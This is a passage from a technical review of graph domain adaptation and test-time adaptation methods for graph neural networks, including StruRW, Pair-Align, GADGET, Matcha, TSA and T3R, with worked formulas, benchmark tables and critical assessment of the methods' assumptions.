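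Liu and colleagues call this a conditional structure shift, a change in how nodes connect given their classes. They also constructed a pair of CSBM graphs in which a balanced mix of neighbours indicates one class in the source and the other in the target. On these graphs, a one-layer GNN with matched representations misclassifies at least 25% of the target nodes whose features are missing. Without the matching requirement, at least one GNN has an error that approaches zero as the graphs grow.

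### Giving source links new weights

StruRW, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed, changes the source graph so that its neighbourhoods resemble those in the target graph. It first estimates how likely a link is between each pair of classes:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of links between classes } i \text{ and } j}{n_i \times n_j}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of nodes in class $i$. Each source link between classes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight $B_{ij}^T / B_{ij}^S$. If the probability of a link between them is 0.005 in the source and 0.01 in the target, the weight is 2. A source node with eight neighbours in its own class and two in the other then averages them as if it had eight and four. The other class's share rises from 20% to 33%, as it would in a target graph where only links between classes were twice as likely.

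The target classes are unknown, so StruRW uses pseudo-labels and updates the weights during training. It uses the weight $(1 - \lambda) + \lambda B_{ij}^T / B_{ij}^S$ to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a ratio of 2 gives a weight of 1.5.

The researchers tested this on CSBM graphs with three classes. Links between classes had a probability of 0.002 in the target and up to 0.016 in the source, so at the largest shift these source links need a weight of one eighth. At that shift, ordinary training reached 36.5% accuracy, adversarial alignment 64.3% and ordinary training with StruRW 85.2%.

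StruRW's gains on real graphs depended on the kind of shift. It raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 62.5% to 70.2% when moving from ACM to DBLP, two citation networks with very different link patterns. It had no effect on a version of Cora where mainly the words differed. Adversarial alignment without StruRW did worse than ordinary training on both.

These tests were not fully unsupervised, because the researchers used the true labels of 20% of the target nodes to choose the best model and to help estimate the target link probabilities. A bank with no labels from the lender could not do either of these things.

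### Correcting for class proportions

StruRW does not correct for label shift, which can change neighbourhoods even when no link probability changes. Suppose that in both graphs, two accounts are linked with probability 0.02 if they share a class and 0.005 if they do not. In a source graph with 1,000 honest and 1,000 fraudulent accounts, an honest account has about 20 honest neighbours and 5 fraudulent ones. In a target graph with 1,900 honest and 100 fraudulent accounts, it has about 38 honest neighbours and 0.5 fraudulent ones. The fraudulent share of its neighbours falls from 20% to 1.3%, but StruRW still gives every edge a weight of 1.

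Pair-Align, the method in *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, instead uses the ratio of the neighbour shares themselves:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{P_T(\text{neighbour in class } j \mid \text{node in class } i)}{P_S(\text{neighbour in class } j \mid \text{node in class } i)}$$

In the example, a fraudulent neighbour of an honest account gets a weight of 0.013/0.2, or 0.065, and an honest neighbour gets 1.23.

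A second set of weights, $\beta$, corrects the training error for the mix of classes. Counting pseudo-labels would give a biased estimate of that mix, so Pair-Align takes the classifier's known mistakes into account. Suppose half the source accounts are fraudulent, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. On the target graph it flags 17% of accounts. If a share $x$ of these accounts is fraudulent, then

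$$0.8x + 0.1(1 - x) = 0.17$$

which gives $x = 0.10$. Training then multiplies the error on each fraudulent source account by 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and on each honest one by 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. Pair-Align estimates $\gamma$ in much the same way, using the pairs of predicted classes at the two ends of each link.

The calculation is valid only if each class has the same distribution of representations in both graphs, which the link weights are meant to achieve. Pair-Align therefore starts with all weights at 1 and alternates between training the model and re-estimating the weights. A penalty keeps the weights close to 1 while the predictions are still poor.

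The particle data show when each correction helps. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the sought particles that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. The number after "PU" is the average number of other collisions.

| F1 score | PU10 to PU30 | PU30 to PU10 | PU30 to PU140 | PU140 to PU30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.2 | 64.2 | 18.8 | 33.0 |
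| Adversarial alignment | 50.0 | 64.6 | 28.2 | 22.0 |
| StruRW | 52.4 | 67.7 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Pair-Align, link weights only | 56.0 | 58.4 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| Pair-Align, class weights only | 46.8 | 67.1 | 36.3 | 46.4 |
| Pair-Align, both | 55.5 | 68.3 | 40.5 | 51.2 |

Link weights accounted for most of the improvement when the model moved to heavier pileup. In the opposite direction, class weights mattered more, because pileup particles greatly outnumber the others in the heavy-pileup training data. Using only one correction could give worse results than ordinary training, as link weights alone did from PU30 to PU10. The gain from 33.0 to 51.2 is uncertain, because the score for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 28.8 across runs. Changing the physical process instead of the pileup mostly shifts the features, and in that case all the methods scored about the same.

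The largest test split about 380,000 papers by country and had the model predict each paper's publication venue. With US papers as the source and Chinese papers as the target, accuracy was 26.9% with ordinary training, 24.2% with adversarial alignment, 31.6% with StruRW and 40.1% with Pair-Align. Pair-Align needs the source graph throughout training, whereas TSA, a later method, corrects for changed neighbourhoods without it.

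### Limiting how strongly a model reacts

Reweighting changes the data. You, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Domain Adaptation via Theory-Grounded Spectral Regularization*, instead looked at how much of the difference between two sets of graphs reaches the model's output. In their version of the bound, the distance term is

$$2\, C_f\, C_g\, W_1\big(P_S(G), P_T(G)\big)$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of source and target graphs. $C_f$ is the most that the GNN's representation can change per unit of change in the graph, and $C_g$ is the same limit for the classifier. The developer cannot change $W_1$, but halving $C_f$ halves the whole term. The cost is that a GNN that barely reacts to its input cannot separate the classes well, so $\omega$ may rise.

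To find $C_f$, You and colleagues treated the GNN as a filter. The adjacency matrix can be broken down into patterns, each with a number $\lambda$ (its eigenvalue), and the filter multiplies each pattern by $S(\lambda)$. Two properties of $S$ then matter:

- Spectral smoothness is how steeply $S$ can change, and it controls the reaction to changed links.
- Maximum frequency response is the largest size of $S$, and it controls the reaction to changed features.

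For $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, the filters $S(\lambda) = \lambda$ and $S(\lambda) = \lambda^4$ both have a maximum response of 1. The steepest slope is 1 for the first filter and 4 for the second, so the second can react more strongly to changed links but not to changed features.

The researchers added a penalty for each property. Based on their analysis, they recommend the smoothness penalty when features are reliable but links differ between the graphs, and the response penalty when the reverse is true. Tests on paper topics over time and on protein networks from different species supported this. The basic bound assumes that the same graph implies the same label everywhere, which is not true in the particle example. A second version drops that assumption but needs a few target labels.

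The survey *Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) also describes DASGA, an older spectral method that learns a mapping between the patterns of the two graphs. Calculating these patterns takes a lot of computation for large graphs. In *Disentangled Graph Spectral Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues avoid this calculation by approximating the filter with polynomials, and they derive their own bound.

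### The cheapest way to match two graphs

The distances described so far compare distributions of representations or of whole graphs. Comparing two individual graphs is harder when no one knows which nodes correspond. *Can Modifying Data Address Graph Domain Adaptation?* (2024) compares the link matrices of small neighbourhoods in the two graphs, and proves that the resulting distance limits how much a GNN's representations of them can differ.

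The fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance looks for the matching of nodes that costs least in both features and links. With the usual squared costs, it is

$$d_{\text{FGW}}^2 = \min_{\pi} \Big[ (1-\alpha) \sum_{u,v} M_{uv}^2\, \pi_{uv} + \alpha \sum_{u,u',v,v'} \big(A_{uu'} - A'_{vv'}\big)^2\, \pi_{uv}\, \pi_{u'v'} \Big]$$

Here $\pi_{uv}$ is how much of source node $u$ the matching assigns to target node $v$, and $M_{uv}$ is the difference between their features. $A$ and $A'$ are the adjacency matrices of the two graphs, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of links relative to features.

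Suppose the source graph has two linked accounts with 1 and 3 transfers a day, and the target graph has two unlinked accounts with 2 and 3. Each account carries half of its graph's weight. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 3 gives a feature difference of ½ × 1² = 0.5, while the opposite matching gives 2.5. The missing link gives a structural difference of 0.5 under either matching. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared distance is 0.5 and the distance is 0.71.

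The best matching also gives a graph halfway between the two. Its accounts have 1.5 and 3 transfers a day and a link of weight 0.5, and it is a distance of 0.35 from each original graph.

### Adapting in small steps

Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Pave Your Own Path*, used such in-between graphs to handle shifts that are too large for direct adaptation. Hanghang Tong, one of the two leaders of NetSafe, is a co-author. Their method, GADGET, works as follows:

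1. Train a model on the labelled source graph.
2. Find the cheapest matching between the source and target graphs, and blend them in equal steps along the shortest path between them.
3. Use the current model to give pseudo-labels to the next graph on the path, with more weight on confident predictions.
4. Train the next model on those pseudo-labels, and repeat until the model reaches the target graph.

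The training in step 4 can use any existing adaptation method, including StruRW. An exact blend would need a node for every pair of source and target nodes, which is a million nodes for two graphs of 1,000 nodes each, so GADGET uses an approximation with far fewer.

With $K$ steps and graphs $H_0, \dots, H_K$ along the path, Zeng and colleagues proved that

$$\epsilon_T \leq \epsilon_S + C_f\, \delta K + C \sum_{t=1}^{K} d_{\text{FGW}}(H_{t-1}, H_t)^q$$

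Here $\delta$ is the largest change in the model's predictions in one training step, $q$ is a number above 1, and $C_f$ and $C$ are constants ($C_f$ differs from the one in You and colleagues' bound). The last term grows with the length of the path, so the shortest path gives the best bound. With equal steps along it, the sum becomes $d^q / K^{q-1}$, where $d$ is the distance between the source and target graphs.

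Suppose $q = 2$, $C d^2 = 0.6$ and $C_f \delta = 0.05$. One step then adds 0.65 to the source error, three steps add 0.35, and ten add 0.56. Too few steps leave large gaps between graphs, and too many let training errors build up.

The proof assumes that nodes with similar neighbourhoods get similar representations, that the network's weights are limited in size, and that similar representations have similar errors. The pileup example violates the last assumption, because identical neighbourhoods there can have different labels.

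The requirement that $q$ exceed 1 is a more general weakness. It means that a small change in a representation must change the error by a much smaller amount. Zeng and colleagues call their conditions mild and say that standard error measures satisfy them. However, the cross-entropy generally changes in proportion to a small change in the representation, which corresponds to $q = 1$. The last term is then $C d$ for any number of steps, and the bound is smallest with a single step. The support for gradual adaptation therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

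GADGET improved on direct adaptation by an average of 6.77% on flight networks between airports, 3.58% on social networks and 3.43% on citation networks. The paper's headline accuracy gain of "up to 6.8%" is the airport average. On CSBM graphs with large artificial shifts, the average gain was 36.51%. Three steps worked best overall in a test on CSBM graphs, and training time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps.

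Wrong pseudo-labels are the main risk, since each model is trained on the previous model's predictions, including the wrong ones. If each step turned 5% of the remaining correct labels into wrong ones and corrected none, 86% would still be correct after three steps but only 60% after ten. GADGET's confidence weights reduce the problem only when the wrong predictions are also uncertain. When there was no shift, GADGET did worse than direct adaptation, so a developer without target labels would have to judge beforehand whether the shift was large enough to justify the extra steps.

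Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning*, also use the FGW distance to generate graphs between the source and target. At each stage, they add the nodes closest to the current training data and gradually drop old ones, rather than training on a whole generated graph. This lets them change the step size without generating new graphs. Across 15 datasets, their method beat the best competing method by an average of 5.02%. Their analysis also favours a moderate number of steps, and it assumes that the same features and links imply the same label in both graphs.

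### Sixteen methods on the same graphs

Researchers often tested these methods on different data and against few competitors. *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares 16 of the methods on 74 pairs of source and target graphs. Its benchmark, GDABench, came out before GADGET. It also includes simple combinations of a standard GNN with an alignment method from image recognition, and versions of these that learn from the unlabelled target graph as well.

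The table shows one task from each of the five datasets. SpecReg is the spectral method from You and colleagues. The scores are out of 100, but the measures differ, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Method | Airports, Europe to US | Blogs, 1 to 2 | Papers, DBLP to ACM | Twitch, Germany to Portugal | Papers, Japan to France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDA-GCN | 41.6 | 27.6 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 11.6 |
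| StruRW | 45.9 | 40.0 | 64.2 | 58.7 | 12.9 |
| Pair-Align | 42.4 | 32.2 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 23.7 |
| SpecReg | 37.6 | 28.3 | 66.3 | 55.9 | 20.2 |
| A2GNN | 50.6 | 22.6 | 74.1 | 61.8 | 25.8 |
| Simple GNN with alignment | 55.3 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 58.3 | 15.2 |
| The same, also learning from the target graph | 58.1 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 61.6 | 21.4 |

No method did best on every task. A2GNN, from *Rethinking Propagation for Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024), had the highest score of the seven on three tasks and the lowest on the blogs. It runs more rounds of neighbour averaging on the target graph than on the source graph. The benchmark is independent of most of the methods, but its paper shares several authors with A2GNN's.

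The simple GNNs beat most of the specialised methods. Part of their lead may come from having more settings to choose from, because the two rows for simple GNNs cover 14 and 42 combinations.

Rankings also changed between studies. For adaptation from DBLP to ACM, the Pair-Align paper reported 63.4% for its own method and 52.1% for StruRW, while GDABench put StruRW ahead by more than seven points. The studies used different set-ups, so neither result shows which method is better in general. But Pair-Align did well in both studies on papers split by country, where link patterns and class proportions shift strongly.

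On the Twitch and country datasets, where class proportions differed most, a network that did not use the links generally did better than a one-layer GCN with the same alignment method.

The choice of node features could matter more than the choice of adaptation method. On ogbn-arxiv, the researchers trained on papers up to 2016 and tested on papers from 2016 to 2018. With the original features, five methods scored between 50.9% and 61.9%. The researchers then made new features from each paper's text combined with a language model's predictions and explanations. With a simple word-based encoding, AdaGCN, an adversarial method, rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but UDA-GCN fell from 52.4% to 43.6%. With a larger pretrained encoder not tuned for the task, all five scored below 40%.

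## Adapting a deployed model without the training graph (2021 to 2026)

StruRW, Pair-Align and GADGET all use the labelled source graph to adapt a model, but many people who run a model do not have that graph. A bank that buys a fraud detection model from another company will probably receive the trained weights without the customer records used to train it. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example from the Large Hadron Collider, where a model may have to adapt while the particle detector runs, possibly on small embedded computers that cannot store or reprocess the training data.

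A deployed model can perform worse over time if it isn't adapted. In *Avoiding Structural Pitfalls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a GCN to find illicit Bitcoin transactions. Its F1 score fell from 78.8% on the validation period just after the training data to 51.0% on the later test period.

Test-time adaptation fits a trained model to an unlabelled target graph without the source graph. It therefore lacks a safeguard that source labels provide in domain adaptation, where a change that ruins the classifier also raises the error on the source graph.

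### Early routes

The first widely used methods came from image recognition in 2021. Tent adjusts a network's normalisation settings, which rescale the numbers between layers, to make its predictions more confident. It measures confidence by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 prediction has 0.06. T3A leaves the model unchanged. It uses the model's predictions to estimate a typical representation of each class, then assigns each item to the class whose representation is nearest. Both methods treat items as independent, but nodes in a graph depend on each other.

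Graph researchers then tried three approaches. In one, SOGA changes the model's weights to maximise the mutual information between its inputs and outputs, which rewards predictions that are confident for each node but varied across the graph. SOGA also encourages similar predictions for nodes that are neighbours or structurally similar, so it suits only graphs with high homophily, according to Bao and colleagues.

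The mutual-information term has another weakness when classes are unequal in size. If one account in a thousand is fraudulent, perfect predictions score 0.011 bits, while predictions that confidently label half the accounts fraudulent score 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

GT3 classifies whole graphs and updates the model on a self-supervised task, which takes its labels from the data itself. One such task is predicting hidden node features from the rest. Methods designed for images are easier to apply to whole graphs than to linked nodes, because whole graphs are separate items.

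GTrans keeps the model fixed and edits the features and links of the target graph. It looks for edits that keep a node's representation similar when some links are randomly deleted, but different from representations computed with shuffled features. In Bao and colleagues' tests, each step of GTrans took nearly five times as long as an ordinary prediction.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

Bao and colleagues asked why methods such as Tent and T3A recover much less accuracy after structure shift than after attribute shift. They divided a GNN into a part $f$ that produces node representations and a classifier $g$ that turns these into labels. The accuracy lost between source $S$ and target $T$ then has two parts:

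$$\underbrace{\text{Acc}_S(g_S, f_S) - \max_{g} \text{Acc}_T(g, f_S)}_{\text{representation damage}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_{g} \text{Acc}_T(g, f_S) - \text{Acc}_T(g_S, f_S)}_{\text{classifier bias}}$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the source graph and 70% accurate on the target graph, and the best possible new classifier using the same representations would reach 75% on the target graph. Classifier bias then accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points lost. The other 15 come from representation damage, which no change to the classifier can repair.

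For a one-layer GCN on CSBM graphs, attribute shift provably causes only classifier bias, and structure shift causes only representation damage. To illustrate attribute shift, suppose honest accounts average 2 transfers a day and fraudulent ones 10, so a threshold of 6 separates them well. If everyone in a new country makes 3 more transfers a day, a threshold of 9 works just as well.

Both results depend on the kind of shift. The proof for attribute shift assumes that the two class means move by the same amount. If honest accounts rose to 5 transfers while fraudulent ones fell to 7, the classes would overlap more, and no threshold would restore the accuracy. The proof for structure shift assumes that homophily falls but stays above one half.

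### How much adaptation can recover

The model in the proof gives each node the representation

$$z_v = x_v + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{d} \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the average of the neighbours counts. The two classes have feature means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the noise in each feature has variance 1. If every node has degree $d$ and homophily $h$, the accuracy with the best classifier is

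$$\text{Accuracy} = \Phi\left( \sqrt{\frac{d}{d + \gamma^2}} \cdot |1 + \gamma(2h - 1)| \cdot \|\mu\| \right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The middle factor is the signal, which weakens as more neighbours come from the other class. The square root accounts for noise, which averages out better when there are many neighbours. Accuracy is highest at $\gamma = d(2h - 1)$.

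For a source graph with $d = 10$, $h = 1$ and $\|\mu\| = 0.5$, the best $\gamma$ is 10. The expression in brackets is 0.302 × 11 × 0.5 = 1.66, so the accuracy is 95.1%. If homophily falls to 0.7, the middle factor drops from 11 to 5 and accuracy falls to 77.5%.

| Target graph | Accuracy with γ = 10 | Best γ | Accuracy with best γ | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, h = 1 (no shift) | 95.1% | 10 | 95.1% | 0 |
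| d = 10, h = 0.7 | 77.5% | 4 | 79.0% | 16.1 |
| d = 10, h = 0.5 | 56.0% | 0 | 69.1% | 26.0 |
| d = 1, h = 1 | 70.8% | 1 | 76.0% | 19.1 |

At $h = 0.7$, the best change of $\gamma$ recovers 1.5 of the 17.6 points of accuracy lost. At $h = 0.5$, it recovers 13.1 of 39.1. Links in that graph carry no information about class, so no other method could exceed 69.1%, the accuracy from features alone. Most of the loss in these examples occurs because the target graph is less informative, which adaptation cannot change.

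The outlook is much better when links reverse their meaning. With the best $\gamma$, the formula becomes

$$\Phi\left( \sqrt{1 + (2h-1)^2 d} \cdot \|\mu\| \right)$$

which is the same for $h = 0.8$ and $h = 0.2$. With $d = 10$ and $\|\mu\| = 0.5$, both give 85.8%. A neighbour that usually belongs to the other class is as informative as one that usually belongs to the same class, once the model gives it a negative weight. Without adaptation, a model trained at $h = 0.8$ would be only 27.2% accurate at $h = 0.2$. Reversing its classifier's labels would raise this to 72.8%, so classifier bias also matters once homophily falls below one half.

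### Matcha's clustering loss

The target graph has no labels, so a developer cannot calculate its homophily or the best $\gamma$. Matcha, the method that Bao and colleagues proposed, instead looks for the neighbour weights that best separate the predicted classes. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

The first quantity is the sum of squared distances from each node to the centre of its predicted class. The second is the sum of squared distances from each class centre to the centre of all nodes, weighted by class size. Nodes with uncertain predictions count partly towards each class.

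Suppose four nodes have the values 1, 2, 8 and 9, and the model puts the first two in one class and the last two in the other. The loss is 1/50 = 0.02. For the values 3, 5, 5 and 7, split the same way, it is 4/8 = 0.5. Multiplying every value by ten leaves both losses unchanged. Entropy can change with scale, because a model with a linear classifier can become more confident just by making all its representations larger.

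Matcha works with GNNs that have an adjustable weight for each distance, such as GPRGNN. It repeats two steps:

1. Predict the classes, either with the current model or with another adaptation method such as Tent.
2. Adjust the distance weights slightly to reduce the clustering loss.

In most of the tests this meant changing only ten numbers, and each round added about 12% to the time of an ordinary prediction.

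The choice of loss made a large difference. On CSBM graphs whose homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the clustering loss raised accuracy from 73.6% to 89.7%, compared with 75.9% for entropy and 77.3% for pseudo-labels. The clustering loss measures only how compact the predicted groups are. If accounts form tight clusters by country, a model that separates them by country instead of by fraud could also achieve a low loss.

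### Matcha's gains

| Accuracy | Unadapted | Matcha | Tent | Tent and Matcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSBM, homophily 0.8 to 0.2 | 73.6% | 89.7% | 74.6% | 89.9% |
| CSBM, degree 10 to 2 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| CSBM, homophily 0.8 to 0.2, features also shifted | 61.1% | 85.3% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| Syn-Cora, homophily 0.8 to 0.2 | 65.7% | 79.0% | 66.3% | 78.9% |
| Syn-Products, homophily 0.8 to 0.2 | 37.8% | 69.8% | 29.1% | 68.5% |
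| Twitch, between language groups | 56.2% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv, over time | 41.1% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 35.2% |

The third row supports the division into two kinds of damage. When both features and links shifted, Tent and Matcha each recovered part of the loss, and together they recovered more than either did alone.

The largest gain, 32 points, was on Syn-Products, which has real node features but artificial links. In the two-class CSBM test, the shift reversed whether links mostly joined nodes of the same class or of different classes, which is the favourable case in the formula. Syn-Cora has five classes, so if these are about equally common, random links would give a homophily of 0.2. Matcha's gain on Syn-Cora may therefore come mostly from learning to rely less on neighbours.

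Matcha gained less than one point on Twitch and ogbn-arxiv, even though the researchers had deleted some same-class links from the target graphs to enlarge the shift. The evidence for large gains on real networks is therefore weak.

Bao and colleagues also attacked the Syn-Cora target graph with PR-BCD. With 20% of links changed, the unadapted model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 45.5%, while accuracy with Matcha fell from 79.0% to 76.6%. They suggest that the attack resembled a homophily shift, since it lowered homophily from 0.21 to 0.17. They do not describe an attack designed to mislead the adaptation, so this result does not show how well Matcha would withstand an attacker who knows it is being used.

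### Correcting the mix of neighbours

Homophily measures only the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. Suppose 60% of a biology paper's neighbours are biology papers in both graphs, but the rest are chemistry papers in one and physics papers in the other. The homophily is the same, but a GNN would represent the paper differently in the two graphs.

Hsu and colleagues' method, TSA, corrects for this without the source graph. It uses the same neighbour shares as Pair-Align but reweights the target graph's links instead of the source graph's. Each weight is therefore the source share divided by the target share. If 30% of a physics paper's neighbours were chemistry papers in the source and 15% are in the target, each chemistry neighbour counts double. The developer has to save the source shares during training, which takes a table of only 400 numbers for 20 classes. A bank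 that receives the model without this table cannot use TSA.

Wrong pseudo-labels would put weights on the wrong links, so TSA reweights a link only when the predictions at both ends have low entropy. It then adjusts how much a node's neighbours count in each layer according to the node's degree, because averages over more neighbours contain less noise. Finally, it adjusts the classifier with Tent, T3A or a similar method.

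| Score | Unadapted | T3A alone | TSA with T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSBM, larger neighbourhood shift, accuracy | 61.1% | 59.8% | 81.1% |
| Papers, US to China, accuracy | 31.9% | 41.5% | 41.7% |
| Papers, US to France, accuracy | 24.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| Particles, PU30 to PU140, F1 | 19.4% | 30.3% | 37.3% |

On the artificial graphs, where only the neighbourhoods changed, TSA's structural correction produced the entire gain. On real papers, T3A produced most of it, raising accuracy by 8.6 to 23.9 points on its own across ten pairs of countries, while TSA added another 0.2 to 3.2. The shifts between countries include large changes in class proportions. Hsu and colleagues say T3A handles these changes well because it compares each node with a typical example of every class.

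The final accuracy from the US to China, 41.7%, is close to the 40.1% reported for Pair-Align, which had access to the source graph. The two studies started from different baselines, but losing the source graph evidently did not reduce accuracy much there. TSA was not always the best method. From ACM to DBLP, its best version reached 54.1%, while SOGA reached 58.6%.

### Changing only the features

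GOAT keeps both the model and the links fixed and learns a correction $\Delta X$ to the target graph's node features. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it, argue that searching for better links is difficult and that changing links makes it hard to trace why a prediction changed.

GOAT samples pairs of subgraphs, $p$ and $q$, from the target graph. It looks for corrections that make the representation of one resemble the uncorrected representation of the other:

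$$\min \ \big\| f(A_p, X_p + \Delta X_p) - f(A_q, X_q) \big\|^2$$

The search could end in a useless answer, such as no correction or the same output for every graph, so a small additional network computes each correction from the node's features and a compact summary of the subgraph.

Zhang and colleagues compare the idea to estimating a room's temperature by averaging several noisy measurements. Averaging works only if the errors are independent, and a model that misreads a new type of fraud may make the same mistake in every subgraph. The researchers report consistent improvements across six real datasets and several GNN designs.

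### Updating nearly the whole model

*T3R* (Truong, Lazovik and Degeler, 2026) instead updates nearly every layer. Its main application is water networks, where engineers train models on simulations and may lack the data to simulate a new network.

The model has a shared part that feeds two branches. One predicts the network's next state, and the other reconstructs hidden node features. At test time, the correct answers are known only for the reconstruction task. Earlier methods of this type use the reconstruction error to update the shared part and leave the prediction branch unchanged.

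During training, T3R also learns rotation matrices that align the gradients of the main and reconstruction tasks. At test time, it uses these matrices to turn the reconstruction gradient into a substitute for the missing gradient of the main task. This lets it update all of the main branch except the last layer. But developers must plan for T3R before training, so they cannot add it to an existing model.

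On nine water networks, T3R reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.50 for an ordinary model to 0.31. A harder test, which trained on four networks and tested on a fifth, shows where such gains come from:

| Error on unseen networks | Before any update | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with Tent | 0.360 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| T3R | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.241 | 0.297 |

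T3R's special training accounts for 92% of its improvement over the ordinary model. The first update improves T3R slightly, but after 40 updates it performs worse than it did before adapting.

The choice of the second task matters too. In a preliminary test with 12 candidate tasks, one update based on hidden node features reduced the error by 31%, while updates based on four other tasks increased it.

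T3R's gains on molecules are harder to interpret because the labels changed meaning between training and testing. The model learned to predict whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier and was then tested on whether other molecules bind to an enzyme. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.67 after ten steps, but with such different tasks, an initial score below the 0.5 expected from guessing is not surprising.

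### A stream of changing graphs

A bank's graph keeps changing. If a model adapts every month, it may lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is a problem when old patterns, such as holiday spending, return.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Memory Crystallization for Graph Learning under Non-Stationary Distribution Shifts*, tested a method called EMC on sequences of unlabelled graphs. For each graph, it does the following:

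1. Average the features over several rounds of message passing.
2. Group the nodes by predicted class and condense each group, which produces a small memory graph with 1% as many nodes.
3. Update the model to make its predictions on the new graph more confident, with a penalty if its predictions on the stored memory graphs change.

EMC computes the features of the memory graph directly from a formula, so it does not have to train a second network to generate them. On average, it took 87% less time and used 92% less graphics memory than GCAL, an earlier method that trains one.

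Hou and colleagues measured forgetting by taking the model's score on each earlier graph at the end of the sequence, subtracting its score just after it had adapted to that graph, and averaging the differences. If a model scored 60% and 62% on the first two graphs just after adapting to each, and 57% and 61% at the end, the average is −2 points.

| Score averaged over all target graphs | Unadapted | Tent | GCAL | EMC | EMC, change on earlier graphs |
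|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch, ROC-AUC | 53.9% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 56.0% | +0.5 |
| Facebook, accuracy | 50.6% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 53.1% | +2.2 |
| Bitcoin transactions, F1 | 54.0% | 46.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% | +1.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv, accuracy | 42.4% | 36.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | +1.0 |

EMC avoided forgetting on average, but it gained only two to four points over the unadapted model. On Facebook, it was still little better than guessing between two classes. The ogbn-arxiv result came from GraphSAGE, and with a GCN, EMC averaged only 19.3% on the same data.

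The paper also offers tighter error bounds as evidence for the method. The main inequality holds for any model, with or without memory graphs, so it does not show that the graphs help.

Bao and colleagues used Matcha without any memory to adapt one model to five Syn-Cora graphs in turn, with homophilies of 0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The model's accuracy was within one point of direct adaptation on four graphs and 2.3 points lower on the third graph. Matcha changes only a few weights, which may reduce forgetting.

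### Prompt tuning for graph foundation models

A graph foundation model learns from many kinds of graph before anyone chooses a target. Developers can then adapt it by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the model unchanged. *GFMate* (Jiang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) points out that most earlier methods learned these numbers partly from the source graphs, which ties the numbers to those graphs and to one way of training.

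GFMate learns them only on the target graph and needs a few labelled nodes there. It averages the representations of the labelled nodes in each class to get a class centre, then assigns each other node to the class with the most similar centre. GFMate then tunes a shift for each centre and a weight for each layer's predictions.

Jiang and colleagues' method also learns from unlabelled nodes. They found that pseudo-labels often made accuracy much worse, so they used complementary labels, which record the class a node resembles least. With seven equally common classes, randomly guessing a node's class is wrong six times in seven, while randomly guessing a class it does not belong to is wrong only once in seven.

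With one labelled node per class, GFMate reached 59.7% accuracy on Cora and 56.3% on Citeseer. The best earlier foundation-model method, SAMGPT, reached 52.8% and 47.8%. Results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points for GFMate on Citeseer.

Complementary labels give no protection when there are only two classes, because "not honest" then means "fraudulent", which is an ordinary pseudo-label. GFMate still did well on two-class versions of four datasets, beating SAMGPT by 10.6 points on Cora. However, these comparisons with SAMGPT do not show that complementary labels were the reason.

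### Updates that make a model worse

Tent reduced accuracy on Syn-Products, ogbn-arxiv and several of the graph streams. Such failures are common. Hou and colleagues call the unadapted model a lower bound, yet seven of the ten other methods they tested on Twitch scored below it. Hsu and colleagues' results include several larger losses:

| Test | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, PU140 to PU30, F1 | Tent | 57.5% | 0.04% |
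| Papers, US to China, accuracy | SOGA | 31.9% | 21.5% |
| Papers, China to US, accuracy | HomoTTT | 37.4% | 24.4% |
| Papers, China to Germany, accuracy | Tent | 21.5% | 15.7% |

After Tent's update, the particle model found almost none of the particles physicists were looking for. A likely reason is that pileup particles greatly outnumber the others, and a model can reach very low entropy by confidently labelling everything as pileup. A fraud detector could likewise reach low entropy by confidently labelling every account honest.

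HomoTTT, a 2024 method, uses homophily to select which links to drop and which predictions to keep. It reduced accuracy for seven of the ten pairs of countries.

A method's past success is a poor guide to whether it will work again. SOGA lowered accuracy by 10.3 points when adapting from the US to China but raised it by 10.7 points from China to Russia, even though the data and the task were of the same kind. Without labels, a developer could not have told which adaptation had helped.

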